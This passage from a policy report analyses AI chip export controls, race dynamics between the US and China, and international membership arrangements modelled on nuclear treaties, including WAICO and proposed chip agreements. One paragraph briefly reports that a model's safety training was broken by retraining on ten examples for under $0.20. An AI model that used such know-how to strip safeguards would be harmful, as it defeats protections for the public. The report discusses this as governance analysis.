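up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

The following numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many months correspond to a lead of 0.2:

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls double the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
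| Controls double the lead and the enmity | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls raise the lead by half and double the enmity | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

A larger American lead over China lowers the risk only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity between the two countries. Controls could plausibly raise both, because they slow China's developers and give its government more reason to fear an American victory.

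In the model, a race with fewer teams is also safer. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. This result supports controls that keep new countries out of the race, but it would also support merging American companies.

One weakness of the model as a guide to export controls is that its leader gains nothing by winning sooner and so uses its whole lead to improve safety. A real company earns money from an earlier release, so it may use its lead to release sooner instead.

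In the model, only the lead over the closest rival matters, and an American company's closest rival is usually another American company with full access to chips. Slowing Chinese developers who are already in third place would therefore change nothing in the model. It might matter in reality if American companies fear a Chinese victory much more than a victory by another American company, but the model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other.

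Models also differ on whether secrecy helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67 per cent if both teams know both. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to advance and have to trust each other to hold back. The newer model seems closer to the situation of two governments considering a mutual slowdown. In that case, export controls would improve safety more if the two sides also exchanged some information about what they were building.

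### How have leading companies used their time?

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI was well ahead of most competitors, so this was a good test of whether a leading company would use its lead for safety. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reporting that OpenAI did not keep the promise.

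Leading companies have sometimes limited access to their models. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5, and OpenAI did so in June 2026 at the government's request. These limits gave defenders time to fix software flaws before more people could use the models to find them, but they are not evidence that either company slowed work on its next model.

Government policy has not pushed AI companies to slow down either. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A government that wanted companies to use their lead to work on safety would have to ask for more than the accord does.

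A pause might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge the argument that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so slower development could slow their work too. A company could avoid this problem by training a model and then studying it for months before release, but its lead limits how long it can do that without losing customers. Chinese models are only about four months behind at hacking, which leaves little time to repair the software of hospitals and power companies.

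### How could the controls make AI more dangerous?

A developer that falls behind may cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with people in a simulated race, where unsafe development was faster. Participants' general risk attitudes did not explain their choices well. Unsafe development could persist even when the private risk was substantial, because each participant's willingness to develop safely depended on what the others did. This supports the worry that rivals may rush, although participants in a game have less at stake than governments and make decisions alone.

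Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the reasoning behind a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) no matter what the other does. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They reply that these payoffs leave out the dangers that racing creates for the winner, including loss of control and preventive war. Suppose those dangers reduce the value of racing against a rival that holds back from 4 to 2.5. A country then does best to hold back if its rival does, and racing makes sense only if the rival is likely to race. Each country's choice therefore depends on what it believes about the other, and a broad chip ban gives Beijing reason to believe that Washington is racing.

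By their definition, though, a racing country both refuses to slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Export controls do only the second. A government that restricted chip sales while also restraining its own companies would send a different message. The United States did not do so in 2026, when it combined tighter rules on rented computing with an accord that encouraged its companies to press ahead.

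Critics also argue that chip scarcity speeds up the search for efficient methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be accelerating the Chinese progress they were meant to slow. Once developers publish these methods, smaller groups can use them to train dangerous models too.

Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, and that DeepSeek's V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. On those estimates, a training cost one-eighth that of an American model from a year earlier would be normal. He also points out that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so it was hardly short of chips. OpenAI had no comparable shortage, yet its open-weight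 model was about as efficient as DeepSeek's R1, which partly supports his view.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of an AI race, arguing that there is no finish line that gives the winner supreme power. Like Chatham House, it stresses the value of using AI across the economy. If that is right, a lead of a few months is worth little and the controls mostly harm American companies. But the argument is more about national power than safety, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if there is no race to win.

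Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued for looser controls on the grounds that AI progress had levelled off. That claim looked weaker four months later, when the Commerce Department was worried enough about one model's hacking abilities to cut off every foreign user.

Open-weight models also weaken the controls, because a group that cannot train a model can download one and remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The same method worked on a closed model whose developer let customers retrain it, so keeping weights secret is only a partial defence.

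Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to smugglers, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can monitor them. Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers loses little by letting them run its model themselves. Even so, Gomes wants safeguards built into chips, which would work only if governments could influence who makes the chips and how.

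### Are Washington and Beijing still talking?

The controls have not ended official talks about AI risk. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, a year and a half after the main chip rules. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's Commerce Ministry.

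President Xi then visited Washington. According to China's account of the meeting, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told President Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold further talks by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments. Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid from an American server and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

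Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for cooperation. But on 11 November, Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quoted Treasury Secretary Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that a new dialogue had begun.

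The controls have not made safety talks impossible, but they may still hinder them. The September statements provide for an exchange of views and a way to report incidents, but set no limits on what either side builds. Because the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, either government can also easily suspend them in a dispute over chips or magnets. The new dialogue faced such a dispute eight days after Bessent's announcement, when the November remote-access rule took effect.

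### How long will chips remain a useful lever?

Governments can restrain AI by controlling chips only while dangerous models require many chips. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The two ends of that range support very different policies.

Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100s. Under the November rule, a data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence. If the length of a training run stays the same, the time until 757 are enough is

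Years = ln(100,000 ÷ 757) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

This gives 4.4 years if efficiency triples each year and 1.2 years if it improves sixtyfold each year. Amodei's guess of fourfold gives 3.5 years. BIS could respond by lowering the limit, but it would then have to monitor many more data centres. If the trend continued, a single H100 would be enough to train such a model after three to ten years, and chip controls could no longer prevent it.

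Barnett gives no date for a point of no return and doubts that anyone could recognise it in advance. He identifies other ways governments could lose this means of control. Developers may learn to train a model across many small clusters that each escape notice. Smuggling creates stocks of chips that no government has on record. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than six times Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model, though they are spread among many buyers. The owner of a dangerous model also cannot prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

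The controls both help and hinder governments' ability to govern AI by monitoring chips. Barnett supports restricting chipmaking machines because he wants to keep production in a few factories, where governments can more easily count the chips. But the same restrictions encourage China to build a supply chain that the United States cannot monitor. The Internet Governance Project reports that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from under 15 per cent before the controls to 35 per cent in 2025. Since December 2025, Chinese factories seeking approval to expand have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. Huawei's output is still too small for this to matter much, so for some years most advanced chips will come from companies the United States can influence.

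Barnett also recommends that small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. The same reasoning favours renting chips to Chinese developers over selling to them, since an American cloud company can cut off a customer, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip that is already in China. American policy at the end of 2026 largely does the opposite. It restricts large-scale renting by Chinese companies abroad, while its export licences for the H200 require Chinese buyers to keep the chips in China.

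## What membership-based arrangements exist or have been proposed?

Under a membership-based arrangement, states join a body or sign an agreement and accept duties in return for access, influence or assurance that other members are doing the same. By contrast, countries that buy American chips have to follow rules that the United States writes alone and can change without notice. Governments have used membership-based arrangements to control military technology since 1949 and have recently begun to set them up for AI.

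Designing a membership-based arrangement means deciding who may join, what members must do, what they gain, who checks compliance, and what happens to members that break the rules. These choices affect one another. Strict duties are hard to agree on when any state may join, and they achieve little if nobody checks compliance. Members also have to benefit enough that they would not want to lose their membership.

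| Arrangement | Who may join | What members owe | What they gain | Who checks | What happens to a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM (1949–1994) | US allies | Get the other members' consent before selling listed goods to communist countries | Assurance that competitors will refuse the same sale | Each government checks its own exporters | No formal penalty |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | Exporters of arms and advanced technology, if every member agrees | Control listed goods and report certain sales and refusals | Shared lists and information | Each government checks its own exporters | No formal penalty |
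| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | Nuclear exporters, if every member agrees | Sell major nuclear items only to buyers under inspection | Assurance that competitors apply the same terms | Governments check exporters; international inspectors check buyers | Members consult and may cut off a buyer |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (since 1970) | Any state | Forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, except for five nuclear powers | Civilian nuclear technology and assurance about neighbours | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The IAEA reports the state to the UN Security Council |

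Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate export controls among sellers, as COCOM once did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers buyers access to civilian nuclear technology if they accept safeguards, which are inspections and records used to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### Agreements among sellers

If one government blocks a sale, a foreign competitor can take the order. The United States and its allies created COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to prevent this in sales to the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, which kept common lists of restricted goods. A member that wanted an exception had to ask the others, and any of them could veto it.

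COCOM probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing. The Soviet bloc's main family of large computers, which it began producing in the early 1970s, copied a design that IBM announced in 1964. Central planning also held back Soviet industry, so the lag wasn't due to COCOM alone.

COCOM's best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had described the equipment to Japanese officials as a simpler model that needed no special approval. COCOM had no inspectors to discover this and no power to punish anyone. The penalty came from one powerful member, the United States, when Congress later banned Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

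COCOM lost its purpose with the end of the Cold War and closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of arms and sensitive technologies, but each decides whether to license a sale. Wassenaar's main success is the common list, which the European Union copies into its own law, so German and Japanese toolmakers face similar rules.

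Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree before its control list can change. This became a serious problem after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022, because the others needed its consent to control technologies they wanted to keep from its army. Several members adopted controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and waived the licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. It also negotiated its agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking machines outside Wassenaar.

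The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members, including China and Russia. Its first guidelines, published in 1978, urged restraint in selling plants that could produce material for bombs. That year, France backed out of a contract to build such a plant in Pakistan, though American pressure also contributed.

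Pakistan built a nuclear bomb despite the export controls of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The engineer A. Q. Khan acquired designs and parts for uranium centrifuges from European companies, then ran a network that sold the technology to other countries. In 2003, Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. They had been made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group. A suppliers' group can control only what its members make, so a determined buyer will look for a manufacturer outside it.

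### Access in return for inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967, but they must pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and can be more confident that their neighbours are not building bombs.

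The IAEA checks that non-nuclear states keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these records with what they find, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

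The IAEA's safeguards system took a long time to develop. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency had existed for more than a decade before states agreed on a model for inspections in the early 1970s. By 2024, 178 of the UN's 193 members belonged to the agency.

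South Africa is the clearest success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. The IAEA spent about two years checking the country's records and facilities, and concluded that the programme was over. The inspections gave foreign countries a reason to believe this, which South Africa's new government wanted.

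Inspections exposed North Korea's undeclared plutonium, but the treaty did not stop it from building a bomb. Samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. When it refused further access, the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Any member may leave with three months' notice, and the Security Council can act against a member that leaves only if none of the five recognized nuclear powers uses its veto.

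The Nuclear Suppliers Group strengthened the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 by making full safeguards a condition for major exports. A country that wants to buy a reactor must generally let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities, not just the new reactor. This gives buyers a strong commercial reason to accept the treaty's inspections.

### Safety institutes and Pax Silica

AI's closest equivalent to the IAEA's technical staff is a network of government institutes that test models. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

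The network's members share testing methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the result. This work is useful because governments cannot agree on a limit for dangerous abilities if their institutes measure those abilities differently. But the network cannot force a company to hand over a model, and it cannot punish a member that ignores a bad result. Membership also does not give a country the right to buy chips.

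Pax Silica is closer to a suppliers' group. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to finished chips. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the United States, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing.

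The signatories promise to coordinate investment and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The United States chooses whom to invite, and countries join by signing the declaration. The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspectors or penalties. Members gain a place in American plans for new factories and mines, but no guaranteed supply of AI chips. Access to chips still depends on BIS, which exempted some buyers in the UAE from licences but imposed a licence requirement on Singapore, a founding signatory.

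### China's open-door organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

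The first 29 signatories of the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 and cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's land and people. They include none of the main foreign suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

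Any state may apply to join, and the treaty sets no political or technical test, but the organisation's Council must approve each application (Magliveras, 2026). Members pay annual contributions, on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and can leave with a year's notice. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if doing so does not distort the organisation's aims.

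The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to train people, match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, encourage open-source development and align technical standards. The treaty creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. It does not create an inspectorate, and members have few obligations that one could check, apart from paying their contributions.

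The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 must attend, and if all of them vote, 18 votes are enough, which is fewer than half of the membership. No single country, including China, has a veto.

The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that the organisation could start work as little more than a bilateral arrangement, since two of three members could hold a meeting and take decisions if they agreed. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026 (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*,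 2026). China was then still working to get the organisation running.

For now, WAICO can offer its members training and open-weight models from China, and perhaps cheap AI services. It cannot offer many advanced chips, because Huawei cannot yet make enough for China. Members may therefore want to stay on good terms with Washington too. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed the WAICO treaty while their data centres still relied on American chips.

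### Clubs of the like-minded and open membership

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI agreements, strategies and institutions. They argue that Western-led bodies concentrate on rights and safety and are clubs whose members share certain values. WAICO is designed to admit any state and to concentrate on development.

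They chose prominent examples from four groups: Western bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies from developing countries, and Chinese initiatives. They then coded each from public documents in three ways:

- **Membership.** They recorded the condition for entry, such as shared values, technical capability or region, and rated breadth from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state.
- **Formal structure.** They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, for a maximum of 5.
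- **Orientation.** They scored each document's emphasis on a set of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, then combined five of these scores.

The orientation formula is

Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a document puts more weight on rights and safety. These are some of the results:

| Instrument or body | Condition for entry | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure |
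|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
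| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative it builds on combined open membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues also rated how much each document emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries. None of the eight Western and like-minded examples got the top mark, while six of the other seven did. On this evidence, WAICO is responding to a gap in what existing bodies offer.

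The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's +1.0 therefore does not necessarily mean that it favours development over rights. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently and that they have not tested how often independent coders would agree. They also judged WAICO by a founding statement, in which a body can promise everything, but judged several other bodies by negotiated legal texts.

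The choice of cases also matters. It leaves out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency open to every country that has long worked to close the digital divide. The reason given is that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general body for governing AI. That distinction is fair, but it may not matter to a minister looking for help with training engineers.

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that can now be checked. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries that Western-led bodies largely leave out, and the signatories fit this. They expected no political condition for entry, and the treaty contains none, though the Council could apply one in practice when it votes on applications. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by rich democracies. Of the 37 signatories that SESEC lists, only Brazil, Senegal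 and Serbia had joined both.

The low score for formal structure is already out of date. The treaty provides a charter, voting rules, and arrangements for members to fund the organisation and run its secretariat, although much of this has not been put into practice.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

WAICO requires little of its members, and Pax Silica does not promise its members chips. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a stricter exchange modelled on the nuclear system. An International AI Agency, similar in role to the IAEA, would set safety and security standards for training the most capable models, check that companies and data centres met them, and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any state until it complied with the agency's standards.

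Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the safety institutes, whose shared testing methods could become its first standards. The chips agreement would develop from the existing export controls in four phases:

1. **Identify the chips.** Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
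2. **Follow them.** Every holder of a chip is on record, and if a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors make random visits to suppliers and data centres.
3. **Build in safeguards.** Members require security features in the chips themselves. These could include location checks, limits on connecting chips into large clusters, and a mechanism that slows or stops a chip unless it keeps receiving a signed permission.
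4. **Make access conditional.** Members withhold large quantities of advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The first three phases would improve ordinary export controls even if governments never reached the fourth. Belfield sees this as an advantage because governments would not have to commit to a treaty now.

He argues that chips suit such an agreement better than nuclear equipment does. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The agreement would therefore need only a few supplier countries to start. Countries also can't rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips soon outperform old ones. The restrictions would affect few ordinary buyers, since the most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 chips.

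Supplier countries would have a reason to join even if they lost some sales. If they made their own AI companies follow safety rules, they would not want competitors to move to a "compute haven" with no rules, much as governments dislike tax havens.

Belfield acknowledges three main objections. The first is that restrictions encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and the growth of a rival chip industry. He answers that existing controls already encourage these things, and that there was little smuggling when he wrote in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimates of smuggling weaken that answer.

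He also accepts that the agreement could look as unfair as the NPT, because it would separate states that are allowed to have a powerful technology from those that are not. Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent having to accept inspections before they could buy chips. The UAE's licence exemption has since made it harder to demand inspections there.

Finally, China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. Still, membership could in principle give China a way to regain access to chips, which he contrasts with controls that offered no way back. But since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license the H200 to China without any inspection of how Chinese developers train their models. China would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips if it could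 get good ones through trade talks.

The plan depends on the best models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips, an assumption Belfield states openly. He says the case would be much weaker if training became far more efficient or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The plan also requires members to regulate their own developers, and the United States would have difficulty leading such an agreement while its companies' main safety commitments remained voluntary.

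### Trager's certification of countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would check governments instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for how a country oversees civilian AI. Each country would write these standards into its own law and use its own regulator to license and inspect developers. The organization would certify a country if it found that the laws were adequate and that the regulator enforced them.

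Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from countries without a certificate. They could also ban exports to those countries of specialised chips and other things needed to build AI. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so each new member would enlarge the market closed to outsiders.

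Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for governments to enforce, and the United States assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet them. In May 2021, it found that Mexico's authority did not. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Because the airlines were restricted for their government's failings, they had a strong reason to press it for reform.

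If the organisation certified countries, it would not have to inspect every large data centre. Governments might also accept this more easily, because foreign inspectors would not need routine access to companies' secrets. Belfield says this differs from his own plan only in degree, since his agency would mainly monitor companies and data centres. He adds that, unlike the IAEA, the bodies Trager and colleagues draw on have no non-proliferation agreement behind them.

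Certification is most vulnerable to a government that passes good laws but does not enforce them. Assessors would have to judge the regulator's enforcement as well as its rules, and members might be reluctant to fail an important ally. The scheme would also not cover military AI, even if the same company built models for both civilian and military customers.

An import ban would be difficult to define. Customs officials could fairly easily apply it to a translation program trained in an uncertified country, but it is much less clear how they should treat a washing machine whose maker used an AI model to design the motor. As more companies use AI, a broad ban would cover most trade, while a narrow one would put little pressure on countries that export few AI products. Restricting chips avoids this problem because inspectors can identify them, but it works only on countries that need to import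 them.

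## How do controls and membership compare, and can they be combined?

Export controls are better at stopping a sale, while membership-based arrangements are better at finding out what a country does with technology it already has. The table compares them on eight tests. The membership column covers only arrangements with real duties, such as the nuclear treaty, because a body that requires almost nothing of its members doesn't restrict anyone.

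| Test | Controls and lists | Membership | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks | Usually years | Controls |
| Reach over states that do not consent | Any state that needs the goods | None, unless members also refuse to trade with outsiders | Controls |
| Precision | Can name one company, but often hits bystanders | Can target a dangerous activity, if inspectors can see it | Disputed |
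| Ability to verify | Inspectors need the host government's permission each time | Members can accept inspections in advance, but not every treaty has them | Disputed |
| Legitimacy | One government decides for others | Members consent, though founders write the rules | Membership |
| Durability through changes of government | A new administration can drop a rule in months | Ratified treaties often last decades, informal deals often don't | Disputed |
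| Cost to the user | Lost sales, strained alliances, retaliation | Limits and inspections at home | Disputed |
| Push to find substitutes | Strong | Weak among members, strong among outsiders | Membership |

### The disputed entries

Supporters of controls can argue that an agreement still needs them to keep chips from states that cheat, but controls are poor at detecting cheating. Ansari points out that the chip rules assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from getting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The rules provide none of these abilities, and American inspectors, for example, need Malaysia's permission to visit a data centre there.

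Membership solves this problem only if the members agree to inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union, a member, kept its biological weapons program secret until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for that treaty because it might reveal companies' secrets. AI developers could make the same objection more strongly, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while one who stole a vaccine maker's secrets would still need a factory.

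Export controls are better than a membership agreement at singling out a buyer but worse at singling out a use, because the same chip can serve a hospital or an army. An agreement could restrict the dangerous activity itself, such as training a very large model without safety tests, whatever the developer's nationality. But inspectors would need a reliable way to tell that training run from ordinary work, and most of the hardware for this is years from being ready.

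Both tools have a mixed record on durability. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months, but the October 2022 chip controls have survived a change of president. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, but the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the US Senate never ratified, within three years. Russia also halted inspections under New START, a ratified treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. An American president would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate for an AI treaty, and without it might sign a deal that the next president could abandon.

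A long-lasting agreement can also become outdated. BIS rewrote its chip thresholds after a year, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement can't change its control list if any one member objects. An AI agreement would need a way to update its technical limits without renegotiating the whole treaty.

The last disputed entry, cost, depends on who bears it. Under controls, exporters lose sales and foreign customers lose access to good products. Membership puts more of the burden on the government's own AI developers, which must accept limits and inspections.

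### Why a government may prefer controls anyway

A government may choose controls even when an agreement would make it safer than controls would. Suppose an agreement would improve both American and Chinese security by 5 points, while controls would improve American security by 2 and reduce Chinese security by 4. An American official who wants the largest possible lead over China will choose controls, because they add 6 points to the American lead and the agreement adds none.

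The government can also tighten controls, relax them or trade them for concessions such as magnet supplies without asking other states. An official can point to a blocked shipment within weeks, whereas an international agency may take ten years to become useful, and the official who backed it will not get the credit.

The drawback of this freedom is that buyers look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the American restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s as an example. Researchers published the methods, programmers built them into open-source software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Chips are much harder to copy, so substitutes take longer to appear, but open-weight models spread much as encryption software did.

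### Which states want what?

The Trump administration mostly uses controls to restrict technology and membership to build industry. Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, had grown to 24 members by June 2026, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI (IANS, *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). According to the same report, the administration sees AI as an economic driver, not a technology to constrain. In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

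Treasury Secretary Bessent has said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. An agreement that limited those laboratories would conflict with that strategy, no matter how well inspectors enforced it on China.

American allies have more to gain from joint decisions, because US rules already bind many of their companies. Chatham House proposes several layers of control, including limits on large training runs, restrictions on who may query a model, and identity checks on cloud customers. It argues that these layers work only if allies share them, since evaders look for gaps between national systems. Allies would presumably want a vote on the rules and a guarantee of access. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that such a guarantee could be fully credible, partly because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors.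 Those companies' growing foreign revenue gives them a reason to keep foreign customers, but the June 2026 shutdown showed that the government can overrule them.

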